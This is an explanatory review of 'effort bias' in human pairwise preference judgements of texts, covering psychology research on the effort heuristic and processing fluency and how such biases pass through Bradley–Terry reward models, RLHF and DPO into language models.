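# Effort bias in human pairwise preferences over texts

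## What effort bias is and where pairwise judgements are used

Effort bias is a systematic shift in people's judgements of texts that comes from effort rather than quality. This can be the effort the writer seems to have put into a text, or the effort a reader needs to get through it and check it. Companies that build chatbots pay people to say which of two texts is better, then train their models on those judgements, so a bias in the judgements can affect how the models write.

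In an invented example, someone tracing their family asks a chatbot whether an English birth record dated 29 February 1900 can be right. One answer explains in two sentences that it can't, because England used the Gregorian calendar, in which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so February 1900 had 28 days. The other answer reaches the same conclusion in five hundred words, with headings, a paragraph on Julius Caesar, a neat table of century years and some advice on archives. Its last paragraph wrongly adds that a Russian record with that date would also have to be false, since Russia had changed calendars in the eighteenth century. In fact, Russia kept the old calendar until 1918, and that date existed there, so a reader who trusts the long answer may throw out a genuine document.

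### Production, reading and checking

Production effort is the work that a reader believes went into writing a text. If one answer is much longer than another, it may look as if it took hours of research. A reader who follows the effort heuristic, the rule of thumb that things are better if they took more work to make, will tend to prefer the longer answer. Production effort is defined by the reader's belief because a language model may have produced both answers in seconds. Style may add to the impression of effort. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesises that complex language leads evaluators to think the writer is knowledgeable, and therefore that the content is true. That is a belief about expertise more than about effort, though the two are hard to separate in practice.

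Reading effort is the time and mental work it takes to read and understand a text. Two sentences take ten seconds and five hundred words take a couple of minutes, which favours the short answer if the evaluator has a queue of pairs to get through. But a long text can feel lighter than its word count if it has clean headings and smooth prose, because these raise processing fluency, the felt ease with which the mind takes in information. Reading effort also affects how much of a response the evaluator reads. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed evaluators' reading through a mouse-tracking interface and found that they sometimes decided a response was the worse one before finishing it. An evaluator who stops halfway through the long calendar answer, for example, doesn't see the sentence about Russia.

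Checking effort is the work needed to find out whether a text is correct, complete and useful. For example, one search might be enough to check a short answer, while a long answer might contain thirty claims, one of them false, stated as confidently as the rest and on a point the question never raised. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* argues that evaluators look for shortcuts, and so tend to judge by surface properties such as fluency more than by properties that take effort to check, such as factual accuracy. When checking takes more effort, evaluators are less likely to find the error that would have led them to mark the long answer down, though the effort doesn't make the answer itself more attractive.

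So an evaluator comparing two texts can be drawn to the longer one because it seems to have taken more work, and to the shorter one because it takes less time to read. One text may also contain an error that would decide the comparison if anyone found it. Whether apparent effort or reading time matters more presumably depends on the topic, the deadline and the pay. A preference for the longer text therefore doesn't show why the evaluator chose it, and an even split among evaluators might result from two strong influences cancelling out.

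### The standard of quality

To call any of this a bias, we need an unbiased verdict to compare it with. The standard here is deliberative judgement, the verdict an evaluator would reach after reading both texts fully and checking what matters. It is close to what *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls deliberative reward, the evaluation a person should apply after taking in all the relevant information under the intended criterion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. It calls for feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Its example is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify.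 Deliberative judgement of such a text is an ideal that nobody will reach unaided, but an evaluator could reach it for the calendar answers in ten minutes with a search engine.

Deliberative judgement is still somebody's judgement. Two careful people can read everything, check everything and disagree about tone.

The standard also allows evaluators to prefer short, clear texts, because ease of reading can be part of quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, includes instructions for evaluators that list clear language and "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as examples of helpful behaviour. The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reserve the top mark for helpfulness for responses that get to the point without unnecessary information. An evaluator who has read both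 calendar answers and prefers the short one for its brevity therefore shows no bias. If she prefers it because it was the only one she finished, she may well be biased, but the dataset will record the same choice in both cases.

"Effort bias" is not an established term. It covers several effects that researchers have studied separately, with different materials and often with ratings of single items instead of choices between two. Psychologists study the effort heuristic and processing fluency, and machine-learning researchers study length bias, a preference for longer texts beyond what their added content warrants. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* attributes length bias to a confusion of verbosity with quality. According to *The “Effort Elephant” in the Room*, a review in a psychology journal, researchers still do not know what cognitive effort is, and some of their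 definitions contradict each other.

These effects share one name because they all reach a language model through recorded choices. The grouping adds no evidence, so a finding that length affects choices does not by itself show that perceived labour does. Nobody appears to have traced effort bias from the reader to the trained model in a single experiment.

### How evaluators record a choice

A pairwise preference records which of two texts an evaluator chose. The dataset of Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA has about 40,000 items, each with a conversation and two possible next replies from different language models. Three to five annotators judge each item independently. They pick a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or declare neither response valid, and they justify the choice in a sentence or two. They may use a search engine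 to check facts but may not consult a chatbot. The team then averages the three scores that are closest together, but discards the item if those three differ by more than two points.

This procedure is careful by the field's standards and yields high agreement, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89. But the filter only catches disagreement, so when all three annotators skim past the sentence about Russia, they agree perfectly and the filter accepts their verdict.

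Some teams ask for rankings and split them into pairs afterwards. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, about 40 people, ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Ranking takes less labour per pair, but a contractor has to read up to nine texts to produce one ranking. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, but this would justify rating each text by itself just as well as comparing texts. *JudgmentBench* (2026) provides more specific evidence for comparison. It built a known order of quality into a set of outputs and asked annotators to recover it. Comparisons recovered the order with a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scores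 based on an expert-written checklist, and took less time. The gap was much narrower on a second measure, based on win rates (0.669 against 0.542). Lambert also notes that a comparison shows only that the chosen text is better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Public leaderboards also rank models by pairwise judgements. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. *DSArena* (2026) describes how the format has spread to code completions inside programmers' editors, to long answers drawn from the scientific literature and, with DSArena itself, to complete data analyses presented as a PDF report or slides. The votes have commercial value, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, puts Arena's annualised revenue at around $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of launching its testing service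 for businesses.

Each of these extensions asks voters to judge something longer and harder to check than a chat reply. Some organisers try to make sure that voters at least read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran for four days online and at a conference in San Francisco. It counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and it discarded all votes from the worst-offending browsers, which left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. Voters who had time to read the answers may still not have read them, and those who read them may not have checked them.

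### From choices to scores

To learn from such choices, developers need to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is closely related to the rating system in chess. It gives every text a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of choosing text A over text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

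Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two about 0.88. Adding ten points to both texts' scores doesn't change the probability.

Suppose 100 evaluators judge the calendar pair and 73 choose the long answer. The model then places the long answer about one point above the short one. Suppose also that 73 of the same 100 evaluators would have chosen the short answer if they had read and checked everything. The model would then have placed the long answer about one point below the short one, so effort bias would have shifted the difference by about two points. In practice, only the difference based on the evaluators' actual choices is available.

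An even split is ambiguous for the same reason. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that two texts are about equally good. Xing distinguishes two kinds of hard comparison that can produce it. In the first, the texts are close in value. In the second, the difference is large but takes effort to see, as with the error about Russia. Xing uses a mathematical model of inattentive evaluators to show that the two kinds can look identical in the data, but the model doesn't establish how often the second kind occurs.

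A reward model extends the scores to texts that nobody has compared. Developers usually take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the recorded pairs. For each pair, training computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula above assigns to the evaluator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen text scores one point higher than the other text and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, and a larger penalty leads to a larger correction. Training discards most of the detail that evaluators supply. Lambert observes that almost everyone who trains on such data reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

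Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model to train a language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the process into three phases:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, people choose between them, and developers train a reward model on the choices.
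3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started, since the reward model is accurate only for texts of the kind it has seen.

People make no judgements in the third phase. For InstructGPT, this phase used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so whatever the reward model had learned from the evaluators, good or bad, replaced their judgements.

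Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step makes the chosen text more probable and the rejected text less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The steps are largest where the model currently has the order wrong. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry model, and the change in a text's probability relative to the frozen copy serves as its score.

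Developers also use AI-generated preferences in this training, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. When the choices are human, RLHF and DPO both start from the same record of those choices. If 73 of 100 evaluators picked the long calendar answer, either method will push the language model towards answers like it, but the record doesn't show which evaluators valued the extra history and which never reached the last paragraph.

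## Effort spent on writing as a sign of quality

An evaluator may pick a longer answer because it looks like more work. Psychologists have studied this mostly by telling people how long something took to make and then asking them how good it is. Their findings have held up better for paintings than for texts, and the texts in preference datasets rarely come with information about how long they took to write.

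### A poem, two paintings and some armour

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt introduced the effort heuristic in 2004 with three experiments. In each one, participants judged somebody else's work, and the researchers varied how long they said it had taken.

In the poem experiment, one group heard that the poet had spent 4 hours on the poem and another group heard 18 hours. Everyone read the same poem, rated how much they liked it and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. The 18-hour group gave higher ratings on a combined measure of liking and quality, and estimated a higher price.

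The painting experiment used two works by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half heard the reverse. They rated each painting separately and then compared the two directly. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Their price estimates shifted in the same way. Since the researchers swapped the hours between the paintings, a real difference in merit can't explain the reversal. Self-described art experts didn't appear to rely on the hours any less than novices did, so hiring experts may not remove the effect, although describing oneself as an expert is weak evidence of expertise.

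In the third experiment, participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armour. They were told that the blacksmith had spent either 110 or 15 hours on the last piece. Half of them saw a sharp picture and half a low-resolution one. Participants gave higher ratings when they were told the longer time, and the difference was larger when the picture was low-resolution. The researchers had expected this because people who see an object less clearly should rely more on what they know about how it was made.

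An evaluator with a long answer and a short deadline is in a somewhat similar position to someone judging a blurred picture, because both have little direct evidence of quality. The blurred picture withholds information, whereas the long text contains it but the evaluator hasn't yet extracted it. A reader who doesn't know when Russia changed its calendar, and won't look it up, might well guess how carefully someone researched the answer, which a reader who already knows the date doesn't need to do. This is an extrapolation from an experiment on pictures of armour, which didn't compare texts that were easy and hard to check.

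### The replications

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *“The Effort Heuristic” Revisited*, repeated the poem and painting experiments. *The effort heuristic*, FORRT's entry in a public atlas of replication studies, lists the outcome as mixed. The team first recruited participants from the online labour market MTurk, and the results supported the original findings for the paintings but not for the poem. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, another online pool of paid participants, with mixed results.

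This complicates applying the effort heuristic to chatbot answers, because the poem was the only text among the three objects. The replication did not include the armour experiment, which produced the finding about ambiguity.

The painting experiment does resemble preference data in one way: people judged two works side by side. Each participant could compare two production times, whereas participants in the poem experiment saw only one poem and one time. Eighteen hours may mean very little to someone who doesn't know how long poets usually take, but anyone can see that 26 hours is more than 4. If that explains why the painting result survived, the effort heuristic should influence evaluators who choose between texts more than people who rate texts one at a time.

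There are other possible explanations. The experiments also differed in medium, and the gap between the stated times was wider for the paintings (4 versus 26 hours) than for the poem (4 versus 18). Participants who are told two different production times and asked to compare the works may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. To isolate the effect of comparison, an experiment would need to present the same poem both alone and next to a second poem with a different stated time.

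People who draw conclusions from effort don't always conclude that more is better. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed participants either to the idea that good art takes effort or to the idea that it takes talent. In another experiment, they prompted these ideas more subtly by varying whether people judged the work's quality or the artist's talent first. Whether participants inferred quality from effort depended on which idea they had in mind. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* reports three experiments in which undergraduates rated the creativity of twenty drawings from a test of everyday creativity ("little-c"). They gave lower ratings when told that a drawing had taken a lot of effort. The proposed explanation is that people praise hard work in a professional but hold it against an amateur.

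It's not obvious which of these a chatbot answer resembles. Five hundred words on leap years may impress someone who thinks a good answer is the product of research, but someone who thinks an expert would settle the matter in two sentences may take the length as a sign that the writer was struggling. A single correction for perceived effort would therefore be wrong for some evaluators and questions.

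### Whose effort, and when

Writers often mention the effort heuristic together with several other effects that link effort to value. These effects differ in who does the work and when the judgement happens.

| Effect | Whose effort | When the judgement happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort heuristic | The maker's | After the work, by someone who hears or guesses how much there was | A reader likes a poem more on hearing that it took 18 hours |
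| Effort justification | The judge's own, spent to obtain something | After the effort | Students rate a discussion group more highly after an unpleasant initiation |
| IKEA effect | The judge's own, spent making the thing | After the effort | A customer values a shelf more because she put it together herself |
| Labour illusion | A service's, or what looks like it | During or after a wait | A travel site lists each airline while it checks fares |

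Effort justification comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict. Someone who has worked hard for a poor result can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the result is good. The effort heuristic doesn't depend on this discomfort, since a reader loses nothing by concluding that someone else's effort was wasted.

People can also apply the effort heuristic to their own work. Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille (2014), in *Work More, Then Feel More*, asked 35 students to write an advertising slogan for an energy drink. The researchers told some students to take all the time they needed and write as many slogans as possible before choosing one, and told the others to use the first slogan that came to mind. The students who worked harder thought their extra effort had produced a better slogan, but independent judges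 found no difference in quality between the groups. With so few students, the judges could easily have missed a small difference.

Like the judges, evaluators of chatbot answers usually haven't written either text, so the IKEA effect shouldn't arise, except perhaps when they edit a response before scoring it.

The labour illusion takes its name from a 2011 article by Buell and Norton. Cocomore's *Effort Heuristic*, a commercial blog post, describes comparison sites that show a loading bar and the names of the airlines they are checking, so that customers feel something is working for them. A chatbot that lists the websites it is searching gives its users a similar impression. An evaluator who sees only two finished replies does not see this activity, so preferences collected from live chat may differ from those collected from finished texts.

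The evaluator's own effort can still matter, because reading takes work. In *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) studied how people value a reward before and after working for it. Their 91 participants repeatedly chose between a sum of money and a mug worth 15 Polish złoty that was tied to a climb of 45 to 270 stairs. One group would have to make the climb to get the mug. The other was told that they had already earned the mug by climbing, and had to decide whether to keep it. Some sessions were entirely hypothetical. In others, participants first climbed 270 steps on a stair machine, saw the mug, and knew that they would receive the result of one of their choices.

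When the effort was real, a longer climb made people less likely to choose the mug if the climb was still to come, and more likely to keep it if they thought of the climb as done. The second effect was small (slope 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). When the effort was imaginary, a longer past climb made people slightly less likely to keep the mug (slope −0.06). The set-up also weakens the claim that participants valued effort already spent, because they had all climbed the same 270 steps, whatever number the researchers then attached to the mug.

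To describe individual choices, Marcowski and colleagues use a formula in which effort adds value and subtracts it at the same time:

$$sv(x) = x\left[1 + \omega\,\delta_1 E^{\gamma_1} - (1-\omega)\,\delta_2 E^{\gamma_2}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the mug's nominal value, $sv(x)$ is what it is worth to the person, and $E$ is the effort as a share of the maximum. The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort's positive effect on value counts relative to its negative effect. The $\delta$ and $\gamma$ terms set how steeply each effect grows and how it curves. With all the $\delta$ and $\gamma$ terms at 2 and effort at half the maximum, a person values the 15-złoty mug at 10.50 złoty if $\omega = 0.2$ and at 19.50 złoty if $\omega = 0.8$. The $\omega$ fitted to the participants' choices was higher on average when the climb was in the past.

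Participants varied a lot around these averages. Before the climb, 41% valued the mug less and less as the effort rose, and 8% valued it more and more. After the climb, the figures were 25% and 16%. For the rest, more than half in both cases, the mug's value rose at some points and fell at others as the effort increased.

The stair-climbing result may not apply to reading, because an evaluator doesn't get to keep the text, is usually paid whichever answer she picks, and may have put effort into reading both. If it did apply, she would hold the length of the long calendar answer against it before reading and give it some credit after finishing it. Testing this would take an experiment with readers, and the stair-climbing study suggests only that such an experiment should separate judgements made before reading from those made after.

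### AI authorship as a sign of low effort

Most people know that a language model can write a page in seconds, so telling readers that an AI system wrote a text should lower their estimate of the effort behind it. If they follow the effort heuristic, they should also think less of the text.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested both steps with two stories of about 200 words, written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story. A line above it named the author as "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or as Claude, or there was no such line. Participants rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how likely they were to recommend it, all on seven-point scales. They also estimated how long the author had spent writing and refining it. Of 300 participants, Todasco and Cesare kept the 254 who could remember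 the author line and answer a question about the story.

| Author line | Average estimate of writing time | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 148 minutes | 4.72 |
| None | 75 minutes | 4.37 |
| AI | 6 minutes | 4.52 |

The time estimates are geometric means, which keep a few very large guesses from dominating. The label greatly changed these estimates but had no reliable effect on the ratings. Readers thought the stories without an author line had taken about twelve times as long as the ones labelled as AI work, yet rated them slightly lower. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of the label but could have missed a small one.

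Todasco and Cesare also found that readers who thought a story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more, with a correlation of 0.29 overall and 0.37 among those who believed that an AI had written it. They take this as support for the effort heuristic, but the causation could just as well run the other way, since readers who enjoy a story may conclude that somebody worked hard on it.

Todasco and Cesare also estimated how much the AI label reduced enjoyment by lowering the perceived writing time. For one story, they estimated that this reduced enjoyment by about 1.0 point compared with the human label, while the AI label increased it by about 1.1 points in some other way. It would be a coincidence for two large effects of the same label to cancel so closely. A simpler explanation is that the label changed how long people thought the story took to write but hardly affected their enjoyment,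 and that enjoyment also influenced their time estimates. The other story fits this explanation less well, since the estimated loss was about 0.6 points with almost nothing to offset it. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that settling the question would require an experiment that manipulates perceived effort directly.

Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than one labelled as human-written, but those who liked AI showed no such difference. The average effect of the label can therefore be near zero even when some readers penalise AI authorship.

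People are much less neutral about AI authorship when researchers ask about it in general terms. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Struggle Premium*, surveyed 70 people, most of them students, about creative work by humans and by AI, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work. When participants selected the signs of effort they recognised, videos of the creative process made up 23.1% of the selections, time spent 15.6% and written explanations 15.0%, with mistakes and changes selected less often.

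This survey is weak evidence for an effect of effort. The question about payment named no particular work or price, and nobody had to pay. In another question, participants chose between human work with visible effort and AI work with no visible process, so a preference for the human work could reflect its author, the visible effort or both. Sultana and colleagues also describe the cues as having a statistically significant effect on perceived authenticity, but their analysis consists of percentages, averages and standard deviations, which can't establish one. The survey does show that people say they value visible human labour, but the story experiment suggests that this stated preference may not carry over to their ratings of an actual text.

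Unlike those two studies, *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two texts. It paired language models' answers with answers that users had posted to the same questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The study asked 100 annotators which answer in each pair looked more human-written and which one they would rather like or endorse. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of 134 comparisons, yet preferred it in 60.4% (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 68.3%), so the lead is real but may be slight.

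This result would be surprising if annotators had assumed that the AI answers took no work and marked them down for it. But Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about effort, and the AI answers may have won because they were better. Annotators also answered both questions in the same interface, so thinking about authorship may have influenced which answers they endorsed.

Authorship labels matter less for ordinary preference data than these studies might suggest, because both texts in a pair usually come from language models and the evaluators know it. If knowing this lowers an evaluator's opinion of both texts equally, the penalty cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model. Perceived effort can change the choice only if one text seems to have taken more work than the other.

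### What labour looks like on the page

Evaluators who see only the text have to guess how much work went into it, and people seem quite willing to do so. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers who saw no author line estimated that a story had taken 75 minutes to write, though a model had produced it from a short prompt. Even readers who knew that an AI had written it gave differing estimates instead of all answering "a few seconds".

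Length is the most obvious sign of effort, but there are others, such as a table, a list of sources or a step-by-step calculation. An answer may also mention an exception that it seems only someone who had researched the subject would know, or refer back to a detail of the question. Correct spelling used to suggest that somebody had proofread the text. The long calendar answer has several of these features, and a person might have needed half an hour with a reference book just to write its table of century years.

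Language models readily add signs of effort to their writing. Zhang and colleagues asked four families of models to write answers aimed at different levels of popularity. When the models aimed higher, they added more claims, evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step justification. In the real answers, popularity was associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. There is no sign in these votes that readers generally reward visible intellectual labour, though votes on a website aren't the same as careful judgements of quality.

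Another part of the same study comes closer to a test. Zhang and colleagues built a procedure that removes over-explained passages from an AI answer and fills the gaps with more concise text, while keeping the answer's position and facts. If annotators had preferred the AI answers for their laborious explanations, shortening those explanations should have made the answers less popular. Instead, the revised answers won 67.4% of comparisons with real answers, against 60.4% for the originals. The confidence intervals overlap, so the revision may not have helped, but there is no sign that it hurt. The procedure could also make an answer more vivid where the context allowed, which may have offset some loss of appeal from the shorter explanations.

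Judging a text by signs of effort made more sense when those signs were hard to produce. Jiga-Boy and colleagues describe effort as a generally reliable but imperfect indicator of quality. One reason is that work can improve a text, since someone who compiles a table of calendar changes by hand will probably look up when Russia changed its calendar. Another is that careless writers seldom bother to make a table, so including one suggests that the writer was careful.

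The second reason can be put into numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose half the answers to a question are sound, and that people write all of them. A table appears in 60% of the sound answers and 10% of the unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with a table is sound is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1} \approx 86\%$$

Now suppose a language model writes all the answers and adds tables almost for free, so that they appear in 90% of the sound answers and 80% of the unsound ones. The chance that an answer with a table is sound falls to

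$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

This is barely better than the 50% the reader would have assumed without looking at the answer. The tables may be just as good as before, but they are no longer informative because unsound answers now have them too.

The first reason also weakens, because a model can produce a table without looking anything up. It still has some force, since a system that has searched for sources and checked its figures is more likely to be right. But a list of sources looks much the same whether or not a person or a model has read them, and readers have to spend effort checking to find out.

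An evaluator who knows that a model wrote the text could allow for this by giving tables and source lists less weight. Todasco and Cesare's readers clearly changed their time estimates from hours to minutes, but that doesn't show whether evaluators have also changed what they conclude from a table. A preference for the answer with the table wouldn't settle the question either, because a good table also makes an answer easier to understand, and an evaluator may choose it for that reason alone.

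## Ease of reading as a sign of quality

Readers tend to think well of a text that is easy to read, such as one that saves them work with a good table. They are often right, since clear writing is part of what they want. But in some experiments, ease of reading also made statements seem truer or their writers seem more intelligent, even when the ease came from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letters.

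### How ease turns into a judgement

Psychologists describe this as a three-step process. First, something makes the text easy to process, such as sharp print, familiar words, a coherent argument or the reader's own knowledge of the subject. Second, the reader feels this ease, and the feeling is mildly pleasant. In an experiment described in a review by Schwarz and colleagues (2021), people's smiling muscles became more active when they looked at drawings that were easier to recognise. Third, the reader treats the feeling as information about whatever she is judging, so ease makes a claim seem more likely to be true, a picture more beautiful or an author more able.

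The third step can go wrong because people notice the feeling more readily than its cause. A text may be hard to follow because its argument is incoherent, the light is poor or the reader is tired, and all three feel much the same. Schwarz and colleagues conclude, as Alter and Oppenheimer did in a 2009 review, that these sources of difficulty have similar effects on judgement. People can correct for a cause they recognise. In one experiment, a hard-to-read typeface stopped affecting people's choices once they realised the typeface was causing the difficulty.

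What people conclude from ease also depends on the question they are asked. They tend to take the ease of reading a word as a sign of familiarity when asked whether they have seen it before, and as a sign that it was on the screen longer when asked how long it was shown. An evaluator asked which answer is more accurate might therefore use her sense of ease differently from one asked which is better written. The usual instruction to pick the better response allows both uses.

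Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Participants judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.49 for repeating a statement.

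Evaluators who compare two answers might be more influenced by ease of reading than people who see only one. Schwarz and colleagues explain that people respond more strongly to changes in ease than to a constant level of it, so experiments tend to find larger effects when each participant sees both easy and difficult material. Wänke and Hansen (2015) note in *Relative Processing Fluency* that ease affects both how much people like something and how true it seems, so either effect could favour the easier answer in a pair.

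The evidence on colour has since weakened. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies that tried to reproduce Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke's 2008 finding that differences between easy-to-read and hard-to-read colours influenced judgements of truth. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier. But neither the contrast nor an unexpected switch from low to high contrast affected how true the statements seemed. Together with published results, these studies also suggested that the effect of colour is less robust than researchers had believed.

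This failure doesn't settle whether easier wording affects judgements. A well-organised answer can save its reader minutes, whereas a stronger colour saves a fraction of a second, and organisation also affects how well the reader understands the content. Colour has nothing to do with content, which made the colour experiments attractive but also means they only loosely resemble a comparison of two chatbot answers.

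People may also be able to unlearn the association between ease and truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that they trust easy statements because, in their experience, ease and truth usually go together. In one of its experiments, participants trusted easy statements less after training on statements that were more often false when they were easy. In another, the lesson carried over from statements that were easy to read because of their colour to statements that were easy because participants had seen them before. But Schwarz and colleagues write that such lessons don't seem to generalise beyond the particular experiment. If they do generalise, evaluators could learn to distrust smooth prose after repeatedly finding errors in chatbots' smoothly written answers, but only if they notice those errors.

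### Long words and simple headlines

In the first experiment of *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) directly varied the wording of excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature. He made a highly complex version of each excerpt by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable word in a thesaurus, and a moderately complex version by replacing every third one. Seventy-one Stanford students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score between −7 and 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

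Replacing words by rule can produce clumsy sentences, so the students may have been marking down bad writing. Oppenheimer tried to rule this out in two ways. He gave 39 students one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and those who read the simpler one rated the author as more intelligent. He also reversed the replacement rule, swapping the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract for shorter ones. Students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified abstract and 4.26 for the original. If mechanical replacement had caused the low scores in the first experiment, it should have lowered the rating for the simplified abstract too.

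A fourth experiment changed only the typeface. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.04 when the essay was in a hard-to-read italic and 4.50 when it was in ordinary type.

Oppenheimer calls the effect of needless complexity "extremely robust", but his results are weaker than that. He reports the main results of the first two experiments as significant at the usual 5% level, but the test statistics he gives correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The third result is almost exactly at the threshold, and the fourth is significant only because he used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Four results in the same direction are still some evidence, but they come from students at one university, each of whom rated a single text instead of choosing between two.

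News sites provide much larger samples, because they often test several headlines for the same story by showing each to different visitors. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 of these tests from *The Washington Post* and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories. They scored each headline for simplicity, using how common its words were, a standard readability formula, its formality and its length in characters. They compared the simplest and most complex headlines within each test.

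Simpler headlines attracted more clicks on both sites, but the correlations were only 0.055 and 0.022. Simplicity therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in clicks at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy. For a newspaper with tens of millions of readers, this can still mean many extra visits, but simplicity is a weak predictor of any one reader's choice. The direction of the correlation was not obvious beforehand either. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another study of headline tests, began with the hypothesis that more readable headlines would do worse.

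The difference was larger in a survey experiment, where Shulman and colleagues showed 524 people ten headlines and asked which story they would read. When the target headlines were written simply, 69% of participants picked one of them, compared with 44% when they were complex. Participants also recognised phrases from the simple headlines better a few minutes later, so they had probably read them more attentively. Neither difference appeared when professional writers, many of them current or former journalists, did the same tasks.

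People click on a headline to start reading, so these results reflect attention more than judgments of quality. They still suggest that professional readers may respond less to simple wording than the general public does, which matters to a company deciding whom to hire as evaluators. However, the professional writers had signed up for a webinar on effective writing and may have tried harder at a task related to their work.

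### When difficulty impresses readers

Many writers count on the opposite effect. In Oppenheimer's survey of 110 Stanford students, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He gives several reasons why this might work. People with large vocabularies tend to be more intelligent. Readers also usually assume that a writer is being as clear as the subject allows, so they may conclude that a difficult text contains difficult ideas. And someone who has struggled through a text may want to believe it was worth the trouble, which would be a case of effort justification.

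The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls an extreme form of this the guru effect, in which readers who already trust an author take their failure to follow a passage as a sign of its depth. Sperber's argument is theoretical, but the Descartes experiment offers a rough test, because Oppenheimer told half the students that Descartes had written the paragraph. Those students rated the author as more intelligent than the others did, but they too gave a lower rating after reading the harder translation (5.6 against 6.5), so Descartes's reputation didn't make difficulty an advantage. The test is weak because each group had only about ten students. The students could also presumably follow both translations, while Sperber's argument is about passages that readers can't understand.

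Students did favour the harder text in Oppenheimer's last experiment. He gave 27 of them an essay that was either clearly printed or faint and streaky from low toner. Those with the faint copy were more willing to admit the applicant (2.0 against −1.8, on the same scale as before) and rated the applicant as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer thinks that they blamed the printer for the difficulty and overcorrected for it. The reversal is large for such a small sample and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

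Printing chatbot answers in a faint typeface is unlikely to make evaluators more careful. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people relied less on mental shortcuts, and did better on logic problems, when they had to read poor type or furrow their brows. This suggested that readers might check a hard text more closely than a smooth one. But in 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the best-known of these experiments with sixteen attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read type did not help people solve the problems.

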